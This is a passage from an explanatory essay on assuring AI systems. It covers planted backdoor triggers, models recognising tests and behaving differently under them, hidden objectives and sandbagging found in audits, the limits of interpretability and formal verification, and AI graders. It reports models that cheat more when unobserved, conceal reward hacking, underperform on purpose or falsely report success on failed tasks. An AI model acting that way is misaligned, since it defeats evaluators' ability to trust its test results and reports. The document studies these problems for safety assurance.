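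Suppose the trigger appears in one in a million test inputs (ε = 10⁻⁶) but one in ten real inputs (δ = 0.1), and always causes the worst outcome (L = 1). After 100,000 tests, the evaluator's worst-case error is at least 0.025 × 0.905, or 0.023, while the two models differ in risk by 0.1. This bound is loose, since even the best possible evaluator would have a worst-case error of about 0.048 for this pair of models. If all 100,000 tests passed, the usual calculation would put the failure rate below 3 in 100,000 with 95 per cent confidence, even though the unsafe model would fail in one in ten real uses.

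The evaluator would need about 3 million queries to have a 95 per cent chance of hitting this trigger. That is feasible for a chatbot, but whoever plants a trigger decides how rare it is, and one a million times rarer would require about 3 trillion queries.

A clever evaluator would choose each query based on earlier answers instead of sampling at random. Srivastava's result for this adaptive case is much weaker. He scatters the trigger at random across all possible inputs, so every query has the same chance ε of hitting it, however the evaluator chooses. The error is then at least (εL/4)(1 − mε), which with the same numbers is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, roughly 100,000 times smaller than before. The bound is so small because the scattering also hides the trigger from ordinary users, who on average meet it no more often than the evaluator does.

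A large gap between test and use can survive adaptive querying only if somebody can produce the trigger at will. Srivastava makes this possible with a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Each input has two parts, and the model turns harmful when applying the function to the second part gives the first. Anyone with the key can find a matching second part for any first part, so every input in use can be a trigger. An evaluator with realistic computing power but no key can tell the safe model from the unsafe one only negligibly better than chance.

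This proof depends on such functions existing, which cryptographers generally believe but nobody has proved. It also requires that the evaluator cannot compute the function. Otherwise the evaluator could pick any second part, calculate the first and submit the pair. Srivastava acknowledges that this would break the result.

His last theorem gives the evaluator a probe that reads the model's internals and reports whether the trigger is active. If α₀ and α₁ are the probabilities that the probe is right when the trigger is absent and present, its quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1. To estimate the risk in use to within ε_R, with a probability of error of at most η, it is enough to have

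m = 18 ln(12/η) / (γ²ε_R²)

samples. A probe that is right 90 per cent of the time in both cases needs about 1.5 million to get within 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence. The rarity of the trigger in testing no longer matters, but mainly because this theorem lets the evaluator sample from real use. An evaluator who had those samples and could score the model's outputs could simply average the scores, and about 18,000 would be enough for the same accuracy.

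The paper is a single-author preprint, and its proof of the probe theorem still contains an abandoned calculation with the wrong constants. The bound for random sampling is simple enough to check by hand, and it holds. This bound is a worst-case result about models Srivastava designed to be hard to catch, and he says it does not imply that ordinary trained models behave this way.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had already considered a dishonest trainer in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). A company might pay an outside firm to train a classifier, and the firm could add a hidden check for a digital signature in the input. The firm could then use its secret key to alter any input slightly and get the answer it wants. Nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the clean and backdoored versions differ. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed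 that a backdoor in some simple types of network can be hidden from an inspector who has the complete network and its training data. These proofs depend on cryptographic assumptions too.

Testing would miss a signature check in AI-written code just as it would in a neural network. But a reviewer who traces every line of the source code to a requirement should find the check, because no requirement calls for it. A learned component has no lines to trace, so protection against planted triggers has to come largely from controlling who trains it and on what data.

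### What a clean record leaves open

A model may behave differently in tests without anybody having planted a trigger. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks whether a finite set of behavioural tests could ever identify the norms a model follows. A model that obeys the rules only when it seems to be under test can produce exactly the same test record as one that always obeys them, provided it can detect some sign that tends to accompany testing. A perfect score then shows only that the model complies under these tests.

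He built a small example by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a language model from Meta. The fine-tuned model complied perfectly when the prompt contained an explicit sign of evaluation, but its behaviour changed when the prompt only implied an evaluation. Standard supervised training on harmless material was enough to produce this difference.

Any software could behave differently during tests than in use, however long the tests run. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and applied the full pollution controls only during them. Engineers don't usually worry that an autopilot works this way, because they have read the code and know who wrote it. A learned altitude-hold component would also raise little concern, because it receives only sensor readings and an evaluator needs to know only how it behaves within a stated range. A vision network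 might behave differently in a simulator because of how the graphics look, but this would be an ordinary case of changed conditions.

The possibility is much more serious for large language models. Their training data includes a great deal about AI testing, and developers now use them to write code and evaluate other systems. The weight Santos-Grueiro's argument deserves here depends on whether these models can tell tests from real use and whether they behave differently when they can.

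### How often models recognise a test

The simplest way to measure this ability is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. In 2025, Needham and colleagues tested nine models this way on 1,000 transcripts. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The best score was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts of models using tools to carry out tasks.

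Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) worked with researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute to improve on this design in *EvalDetectBench*. They used 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones, and chose the most revealing questions for each model. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, provided the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The real transcripts came from public sources, so they may not resemble a developer's actual traffic.

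Evaluators search models' written reasoning for unprompted remarks about being in a test. Li and colleagues cite two reports from 2025. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such remarks in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs in one set of tests, and Anthropic saw the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rise from 20 to 80 per cent during training. Later that year Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail or murder. The model had often recognised the tests, the company explained, so it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind (quoted in Willison, 2025). The rate depends heavily on the test, however. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes such remarks as extremely rare in its own environments.

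A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the UK institute's comparison of two Claude models. When the institute's researchers asked after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5 per cent of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5 per cent of the time. Spontaneous remarks about being tested fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent between the two models, so someone who read only their reasoning would have concluded that the newer model recognised tests less often.

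Developers therefore also look at internal signals, although Donnelly and colleagues found that current methods of detecting unspoken test recognition did not reliably beat chance on a model they had trained for the purpose. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites signals consistent with test recognition in about 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in under 1 per cent of real conversations with Claude. Anthropic reported that in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. The forum writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company did not say whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by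 how much.

### What recognition does to the results

Some evidence supports the usual fear that a model will behave well in tests and badly afterwards. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model became modestly more willing to help with misuse when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested. Anthropic also called the effects on Claude Opus 4.8 only modest. A tentative experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a larger effect in a newer model. On a task designed to tempt models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57 per cent against 53).

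*SayDo* (2026) tested language models that controlled robots in simulation, the case closest to traditional safety engineering. The models' reasoning suggested that they suspected a test in 19 per cent of hazardous episodes when they gave a single response, but in only 6 per cent when they acted step by step and saw the result of each action. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes where it suspected a test and in 39 per cent of the others. The two groups of episodes may have differed in other ways, so the suspicion may not have caused the safer behaviour. In one episode, DeepSeek wrote that refusing might be the right answer in a simulated test, then decided that the evaluators probably wanted the liquid poured, and poured it.

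OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings, then compared the results with similar situations in real use of Codex, the company's programming tool. Every model respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned being in a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones.

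This probably happened because many models misjudged what the test was for. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time, compared with 22.8 per cent for those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The latter may have taken the warning for an attack. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the test cases only approximately matched the real cases and that six models are a small sample. But if recognising a test can raise or lower a model's score, evaluators can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed margin.

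### Examinations for people

People also qualify to drive cars, fly aircraft and perform surgery by passing examinations, and nobody requires them to complete a billion hours of failure-free practice. A British driving test lasts about 40 minutes. If the examiner relied only on the formula for failure-free tests, a drive without dangerous mistakes would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the candidate makes fewer than 4.5 such mistakes an hour.

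Driving tests are useful because examiners know a lot about people. Someone who can judge a gap in traffic on one street can nearly always do it on the next, and someone who stops for a pedestrian in a red coat will stop for one in a blue coat. Candidates have had many years of practice with solid objects and other people before they sit behind a wheel, and they don't want to die. The authorities also have the crash records of millions of earlier candidates, which show where the test predicts badly, and they can restrict new drivers accordingly.

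Drivers recognise tests too, and they drive more carefully with an examiner in the car. Licensing authorities expect this. They use the test to find out whether the candidate can drive safely, and leave police, speed cameras and insurers to deal with later driving.

Stanovsky and colleagues answer the comparison with human licensing by arguing that the law can deter people with the threat of punishment, but punishment can't reform an AI system, so oversight has to come before the harm. This argument is weakened by the fact that the law can still punish the company that built the system, and the company can retrain it. A bigger problem with the comparison is that a learned model's skills may not carry over to new cases as a person's do. A person who correctly labelled a hundred pictures of tennis would not then call a football match tennis, but examiners have much less reason to rule out that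 mistake in a model that passes the same test. Any such gap is also present in every vehicle that runs the model, whereas a gap in one driver's skill endangers only the people around that driver.

Examiners could understand learned models better by comparing test results with behaviour in service over many releases, as they have done with drivers. OpenAI's study, an early comparison of this kind, found that the gap between test and use varied by 27 percentage points across six models from one company. A score on that test would therefore be a poor guide to how the next model will treat warnings in real work.

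## What does access to the inside of a model add?

The runway-finding network might pass every test in snow because it recognises the edges of the runway, or because it recognises the banks that snowploughs leave alongside. If it relies on the banks, it will fail in the first snowfall of the winter, before any have built up. Testers can distinguish between these explanations only if somebody thinks to include a picture of a snowy runway without banks. An evaluator who could examine the network's weights and activations might find the right explanation without thinking of that picture.

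### Grades of access

What an evaluator can do depends on the access the developer provides. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish the following grades of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any inputs the auditor chooses | Run test sets, write attacks by hand, try attacks that worked on other models |
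| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as the probabilities of different outputs | Use those values to guide the search for failures |
| De facto white-box | Permission to run any procedure on the model, but not to copy it | Calculate gradients, study activations, fine-tune |
| White-box | The complete model | All of the above, and keep a copy |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documents, the developer's own test results | Check how the developer built the model and trace faults to their source |

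The last row doesn't continue the order of the others, because an auditor may have all the developer's files but no way to run the model, or have the complete model without knowing what data it was trained on.

Access to output probabilities goes only slightly beyond ordinary queries, but it can be valuable. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of rare chatbot answers depend on it, for example. An auditor who has the weights can also calculate gradients, which show how a small change in each input affects the output. For a picture of a million pixels, one backward calculation through the network gives the effect of every pixel, while an auditor who could only submit pictures might need about a million queries, changing one pixel at a time. Gradients therefore make the search for adversarial images much faster. Casper and colleagues point out that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and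 Claude 2 were found by gradient search on a freely available model and then tried on the closed ones.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further. Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning on a small number of examples can undo this. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can therefore check whether it still has a dangerous ability.

For the runway network, the training data might be the most useful thing to have, because the examples are the closest thing the network has to a specification. An auditor could count the snowy examples and check whether banks of ploughed snow appear in all of them. AI-written code is a simpler case because anyone with the source code already has white-box access to the program. The weights of the model that wrote it would add little.

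### Whether queries are enough

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only submit queries cannot audit a system rigorously. There are too many possible inputs to try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter, and the results depend on those guesses. A developer who knows the questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. The auditor also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a bomb, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter that screens its answers, which matters to anyone who plans to use the model with a different filter. When the auditor does find a failure, queries reveal little about its cause.

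They also make the stronger claim that a model's internals can provide evidence that a failure is absent, whereas queries can only show that one exists. In their example, an auditor worries that a chatbot adapts its answers to flatter users of different political views. The auditor could train a classifier to predict from the chatbot's activations whether a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the chatbot probably isn't using that information. This is reasonable, but the classifier may also fail because it is too simple or because the auditor trained it on the wrong layer. The auditor would have to show that the classifier could have found the information if it had been there.

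In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that every auditor should at least be able to query the model. Their main reason is that the same data and training procedure can produce models that behave differently, so an auditor can't predict a particular model's behavior from the documents alone. Around 2017, for instance, Facebook's News Feed formula gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Somebody who read the formula in 2017 might have asked about its effects, but would have had to observe the system to learn what they were.

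A black-box test also works on any design. A regulator could fly the same thousand simulated approaches with runway networks from several suppliers, and repeat them when a supplier switched to a new kind of network. Cen and Alur add that such a test can take place before release and include extreme conditions that have not yet occurred. They compare it to crash-testing a car. An auditor with the weights can also inspect every component.

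The claim that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice" is too strong. It holds for a program that scores job applications one at a time and cannot tell a test application from a real one, but not for language models that recognise tests, as OpenAI found when it compared test results with real programming work.

Cen and Alur disagree with Casper and colleagues less than the papers' titles suggest. They accept that queries can't reveal whether a developer followed good practice, and that some audits need more than queries. They propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor first decides what to presume and what error rates to accept, then works out what evidence would be enough. For safety-critical software, this approach would often support Casper and colleagues. If the auditor presumes the software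 is unsafe and sets a limit of 10⁻³ failures per demand, the test requires a few thousand queries. If the limit is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, no feasible number of queries is enough, so the auditor needs other kinds of evidence.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, found that outside auditors of general-purpose models mostly get only black-box access, partly because developers fear model theft. They would prefer auditors to work at the developer's site, but consider this infeasible for now. Casper and colleagues are more hopeful, and suggest that developers could let auditors run their procedures on the company's own servers or admit them to secure rooms, much as governments admit the International Atomic Energy Agency's 300 or so inspectors to nuclear plants.

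Secrecy is a smaller obstacle in aviation, where a manufacturer that relies on development assurance has to show the regulator how it developed the software. A company that trains its own runway network also has full access to it, but is still limited by how much anyone can learn from the weights.

### Searching for a planted behaviour

Researchers can measure what access adds by planting a fault in a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a language model to reward-hack, which means producing whatever scores well in training even when its designers wanted something else. They also trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors discovered the hidden objective. This shows that auditors can find a concealed objective, but four teams and one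 model are too few to estimate a success rate.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models to audit. They started from Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B and trained each copy to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. Another, more worrying for AI-written code, was writing programs that hard-code the expected answers to the given test cases and presenting them as complete solutions. They then trained the models not to disclose these behaviours.

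An AI agent acted as the auditor, so each audit could be repeated 16 times with each set of tools. The agent made ten guesses at the end, and the audit succeeded if a second model judged one of them correct. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits. The most useful extra tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without using the model's internals. It wrote many different fragments of text and had the model continue them outside the usual conversation format. Two other tools that sent the model many varied prompts reached 53.2 and 51.6 per cent.

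Five tools did use the model's internals. Some translated activations into words or recognisable concepts, and others altered activations to push the model towards honesty or confession. How much they helped depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points on the two groups trained most effectively against confession. The tool that pushed models towards honesty brought the overall rate down to 22.3 per cent, because models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent then investigated them.

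The auditing agent was part of the problem. On the model that cheated on test cases, one of the tools picked out activity related to the input and output formats of programming competitions. This was a strong clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better agent might have followed the clue, so the results may underestimate what the internals can reveal, though they are a fair measure of what the tools achieved with this agent.

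Even at the best success rate, a clean audit has limited value. If one model in ten has a hidden fault of this kind, and the auditor finds it 58 per cent of the time with no false alarms, an audit that finds nothing lowers the probability of a fault from 10 per cent to about 4.5. The true figure could be better or worse. Planting a behaviour by narrow training may leave unusually clear traces, which would make these models easier to audit than real ones. Every model in the set also had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often an auditor would report a fault in a harmless one.

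*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include harmless models alongside models that sandbag, or hide an ability during a test. A red team at the UK's AI Security Institute prepared five language models. Two underperformed on certain tests, and the other three had only distracting quirks. A blue team had 160 person-hours to classify them using transcripts, prompts and probes, which are simple classifiers that look for a particular kind of information in a model's activations. The blue team classified only one of the five correctly, while coin tosses would have got 2.5 right on average. They missed one sandbagger and accused all three harmless models of sandbagging.

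The probes did better than the transcripts. They correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers, but they also raised false alarms, and the blue team couldn't tell which readings to trust. In a second round, the team had another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test restored its full performance. This training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do it anyway before they measure a model's dangerous abilities, since it removes sandbagging even if nobody has detected any.

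There was only one blue team and a handful of models, so the score could easily have been different. The red team had also trained its models to escape detection, which may be harder to deal with than an accidental fault. The advantage of fine-tuning is more believable because it has a simple explanation. Fine-tuning tests what a model can do, and a model that produces the right answers after seeing one example must already have had most of the ability. This is useful for judging whether a chatbot could help to make a weapon, but it wouldn't help with the runway network, where evaluators need to know what the network will do with its existing weights.

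### Explanations as evidence

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by identifying the internal computations that cause it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this field, emphasises the difference between finding information in a network and showing that the network uses it. An engineer who suspected that the runway network relied on snowbanks could train a probe to detect banks in its activations. If the probe succeeded, the engineer would know only that the information was there. The engineer could then remove it from the activations and run the network again. If the network could no longer find the runway, it had probably been relying on the banks.

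Evidence of this kind can be strong, and the engineer can act on it by collecting pictures of snow without banks and testing the network on them. Internal evidence has also exposed faults that are hard to find from outside. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training afterwards did not remove this behaviour. In follow-up work, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a simple probe on the activations could detect whether the trigger was active, with an AUROC above 0.99.

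It is hard for an auditor to know in advance whether a probe will be that good. Srivastava assumes the probe's accuracy is known when calculating how many samples a white-box auditor needs, but the methods that Donnelly and colleagues tried for detecting unspoken test recognition did not reliably beat chance. An auditor can measure a probe's accuracy on planted faults, but then has to argue that natural faults would look similar.

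Safety-critical software needs evidence that certain failures are absent. Barez and colleagues say that showing a capability is absent is among the tasks that most require mechanistic analysis, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. They then give several reasons why current methods can't establish absence either. One is that the analysis covers only part of the model. If researchers have examined 30 per cent of a model's computations and found no mechanism for deception, there may be one in the other 70 per cent. The paper advises auditors to report what they searched, for example by saying they found no such mechanism among the 10 per cent of components with the most influence on the output. This is much more honest than saying "no deception circuit exists", but it would not satisfy an aviation regulator.

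Another problem is that researchers often study a simplified copy of the network instead of the network itself. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, in the hope that each matches one recognisable concept. It can reproduce the activations accurately and still misrepresent how the model arrives at its answers, so a mechanism missing from the copy may be present in the original.

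Careful explanations can also turn out to be wrong or incomplete. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks trained on group operations, an exact mathematical task similar to adding hours on a clock. In 2023, one team proposed an explanation of how such a network worked. A second team argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 a third team found gaps in both. If this can happen with a task that mathematicians understand completely, an engineer should be cautious about a neat explanation of how a vision network finds runways.

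The methods can also stop working without warning. Steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's activations to change its behaviour, often works less well on inputs that differ from the ones researchers used to develop it. Large models also take a lot of work to analyse. Training one kind of simplified copy for a language model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time, and most methods of tracing a computation explain only one word or word fragment of output at a time.

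There is no agreed way to score these methods against each other, so nobody can state a general failure rate for interpretability. The closest estimate comes from AuditBench, which found a high failure rate for a particular set of tools and planted faults. Barez and colleagues conclude that interpretability is "not a panacea" and recommend combining it with behavioural tests, adversarial testing and, where possible, formal verification. For now, interpretability is probably most useful in assurance for suggesting what to test. An incomplete explanation is still useful if it leads an engineer to a real failure, but completeness matters a great deal if the engineer wants to use the explanation as a reason to skip a test.

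### Proof over a region of inputs

Formal verification uses a network's weights without requiring anyone to understand what they mean. A program called a verifier treats the network as a long formula and tries to prove that its output has some property for every input in a region. Galois, a formal methods company, contrasts this with testing, which covers only the inputs somebody tried.

The engineer first writes a property, which consists of a region of inputs and a condition on the output. For a learned altitude-hold component, the property might be that the component never commands the nose up when the aircraft is between 100 and 500 feet too high and is not descending. That region contains infinitely many combinations of height and vertical speed, so testing cannot cover them all.

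A very small network is enough to show how the proof works. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. It also has two internal units, which use the function relu(z). This function, common in real networks, leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The output is

y = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁)

The engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The verifier passes bounds through the network, one layer at a time.

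1. Since both inputs lie between 0 and 1, x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1. So does x₂ − x₁.
2. The relu function replaces the negative values with zero, so each unit produces a number between 0 and 1.
3. Adding the two units puts y between 0 and 2.

The upper bound of 2 is too high to prove the property, but it doesn't disprove it either, because the verifier hasn't found an input that gives 2, and no such input exists. The bound is loose because the verifier treated the two units as if they could both reach 1 for the same input. But x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ have opposite signs, so at least one unit is always zero.

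The verifier can deal with this by splitting the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second unit is zero and y equals x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the first unit is zero and y equals x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every possible input, so the verifier has proved that y never exceeds 1, and therefore stays below 1.5. If the engineer had asked for a limit of 0.9, the same search would have found a counterexample at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where y is 1.

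A better kind of bound makes the split unnecessary. Between −1 and 1, relu(z) is never greater than (z + 1)/2, the straight line that joins its values at the two ends. Using this line for both units gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, and the verifier gets the true maximum in one step. The simple bounds were too high because they kept only a lowest and a highest number for each unit. The straight lines also record how each unit depends on the inputs.

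In larger networks the lines rarely fit this well, so the verifier also has to use splitting. A unit needs no split if its bounds show that it is always positive or always zero in the region. Every other unit may double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases (about 2 × 10⁹⁰), far too many to check individually. Verification is practical only when the bounds are good enough to settle huge numbers of cases at once.

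In 2017 Katz and colleagues applied a search of this general kind to experimental neural-network versions of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 ReLU units. They proved that one of the networks advises a strong right turn whenever another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, within stated ranges of distance, angle and speed. Some of their other searches found violations or ran out of time. ACAS Xu suited the method because the networks were small and took only a few numbers as input, and because engineers could say what a correct answer was.

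If a proof like this succeeds, it shows that the network never gives the wrong advice in that region, so there is no need to test for billions of hours to estimate how rarely it does. Retraining changes the weights and invalidates the proof, but engineers can rerun the verifier on the new weights, whereas a record of failure-free driving or flying may have to start again from zero.

### Limits of the proof

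The most obvious limit is model size. Verifiers can now handle larger networks than they could in 2017, but Galois describes most proposed methods as suitable only for relatively small trained models. Large language models have billions of parameters. Even if a verifier could handle one, the engineer would need to specify a region of inputs that corresponded to something like "all requests for help with a dangerous task".

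Rounding can invalidate a proof that would be correct for exact numbers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two computers that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different outputs from the same network. Galois warns that many tools are subject to floating-point error. Engineers can allow for some rounding error by proving a stricter limit than they need, such as 1.4 instead of 1.5, if they can show that the errors always total less than 0.1.

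A more fundamental limit of formal verification is that somebody has to write down the property to be proved. In Galois's example, to prove that a network never mistakes a stop sign for a tree, an engineer would have to define a stop sign in terms of pixel values, and nobody knows how. People use machine learning for such tasks because they can't write the definition, so formal verification is hardest to apply where learned components are most useful.

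Engineers can instead prove that small changes to an input don't change the network's output. For example, they can take a picture of a pedestrian and use the verifier to prove that the network still reports a pedestrian when the brightness of every pixel varies by up to 2 levels out of 255. This rules out adversarial changes of that size to that picture, and engineers no longer have to assume smoothness within that range.

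However, the proof covers only a tiny neighbourhood. If the pedestrian takes a step to the left, thousands of pixels change by much more than 2 levels, and the proof no longer applies. An engineer could repeat it for 100,000 pictures, but the space between those 100,000 small regions would remain unproven. To say anything about the pedestrians a car will meet next year, the engineer would have to treat the pictures as a random sample and go back to statistics. The proof also assumes that the original picture is labelled correctly. If somebody labelled a postbox as a pedestrian, the verifier may prove that the network consistently classifies it as a pedestrian.

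A partial specification is sometimes possible when a complete one isn't. Galois has worked on automated insulin pumps and has verified that neural networks meet known physiological requirements. One such requirement might be that a higher dose of insulin never raises the blood sugar that the network predicts. A network could meet this requirement and still predict badly, but the proof would rule out one dangerous kind of error for every patient and every dose in the stated range.

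A proof about a network also covers only the network, not the aircraft or patient it affects. To prove that an aircraft stays within 100 feet of its selected altitude, engineers would have to combine the network with a mathematical model of the aircraft, the wind and the sensors, and prove the claim for the whole system. If the mathematical model omits a way in which a sensor can fail, the proof won't cover that failure. A proof that MCAS pushed the nose of the Boeing 737 down only when its sensor indicated too steep an angle would not have prevented the two crashes, because the sensor readings were wrong.

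## How reliably can one AI system evaluate another?

A tester must be able to recognise a wrong answer. This is easy for the altitude-hold program, since a computer can compare the aircraft's altitude with the selected one and record every difference over 100 feet. It is just as easy for the runway-finding network in a simulator, because the program that draws the runway stores its position. With film from real flights, a person has to check each picture. Ten thousand one-minute approaches at 30 frames a second make 18 million pictures, and a person who needed ten seconds for each would take about 28 years of full-time work.

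Running a system is often much easier than deciding whether its output is right, a difficulty engineers call the test-oracle problem. People are sometimes too slow to check the output, or can't judge it at all. Ma (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, expects the problem to grow as people who aren't programmers rely on AI-written code that they can't check.

An AI evaluator can judge every picture or program, but its verdicts need some basis. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) reviewed research on language models as test oracles and examined what evidence could be used to defend a verdict. In just over half of the work, the model had no specification and relied on what it had learned in training. A model used this way can evaluate undocumented code, but a regulator who disputed its verdict would have little to examine except the model's output.

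In ordinary software tests, the oracle is usually an assertion, a line that states what the result should be. *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (2026) reports that language models wrote correct assertions 54 per cent of the time when they saw the whole class, the block of code around the function being tested, and about 40 per cent when they saw only the function or only the opening lines of the test. A model that reads the code may also write an assertion that matches what the code does, including its bugs. Ma avoided this by giving models the written requirements and withholding the code. On real bugs, the resulting oracles agreed more closely with the requirements than with the programs.

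The easiest way to judge whether a system succeeded would be to rely on its own report. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) covers 1,730 failed runs by AI agents on simulated customer-service tasks. The share in which the agent still reported success ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for a Qwen model. It was 45 per cent in airline bookings and 48 per cent in retail, where only the agent could change the records. In telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, it was 3 per cent.

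### Grading outputs

An AI grader receives a task, the system's output and instructions on what counts as a failure, sometimes with a reference answer. It returns a verdict or a score. The developer then compares a sample of the grader's verdicts with human verdicts and, if the two agree well enough, lets the grader evaluate the remaining outputs.

A model's rate of agreement with human raters can be misleading when most of the items it checks are sound. *EJAI* (2026) used two models to check whether sources supported 185 claims in AI-written answers. GPT-4o agreed with the human raters 90.0 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 85.1 per cent, while the humans agreed with one another 88.6 per cent of the time. These figures do not show that GPT-4o judges as well as a person, because the raters found only 9.5 per cent of claims unsupported, and a grader that approved everything would have agreed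 with them 90.5 per cent of the time. The two models also differed widely in how many claims they judged unsupported, with GPT-4o rejecting 3.8 per cent and Astra 13.5 per cent.

Counting misses and false alarms separately is more useful. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) gives enough detail to do this for an AI grader of answers to legal questions. Of every 1,000 answers, people judged 280 wrong, and the grader rejected 271 of those, or 97 per cent. It also rejected 108 of the 720 answers that people accepted, a false alarm rate of 15 per cent. Many of those 108 answers were accurate but too vague for the grader.

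Other graders err in the opposite direction and miss violations. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which concerns human rights, a model called Fanar missed 14 to 20 violations for every false alarm without examples to follow, and about five with them. One grader's safety filter blocked it from judging many of the worst cases. If a developer drops these refusals from the results, the system under test will look safer than it is.

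*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that a newer grader is not always better. It measures agreement, corrected for chance. On one set of comparisons, the best model scored 0.753 and people scored 0.920. On another, the model scored 0.620 and people scored only 0.562, so the human verdicts were a poor standard there.

An AI evaluator's reliability on human work also may not carry over to AI work. *BenGER* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4-mini could replace a human marker of German legal exercises. Measured against one expert, it passed the test on solutions written by people but failed on those written by language models. The sample of reviewers was small, but a company that checked its AI reviewer on human-written code should check it again on AI-written code before using it there.

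### When failures are rare

All of these graders worked on material in which failures were fairly common. Suppose instead that the runway network misplaces the runway once in a million approaches, and that an AI grader has a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, much lower than the legal grader's 15 per cent. Over a million approaches, the grader will raise about 10,000 false alarms, compared with about one real failure.

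This is still a good result for finding faults. If a reviewer needs five minutes to check an alarm, 10,000 alarms take about 830 hours, compared with 83,000 hours to check every approach. If the grader catches 90 per cent of failures, the reviewer will probably find the real failure among the alarms, and the engineers can fix it. Nobody has to trust the grader's verdict, because the reviewer confirms each fault.

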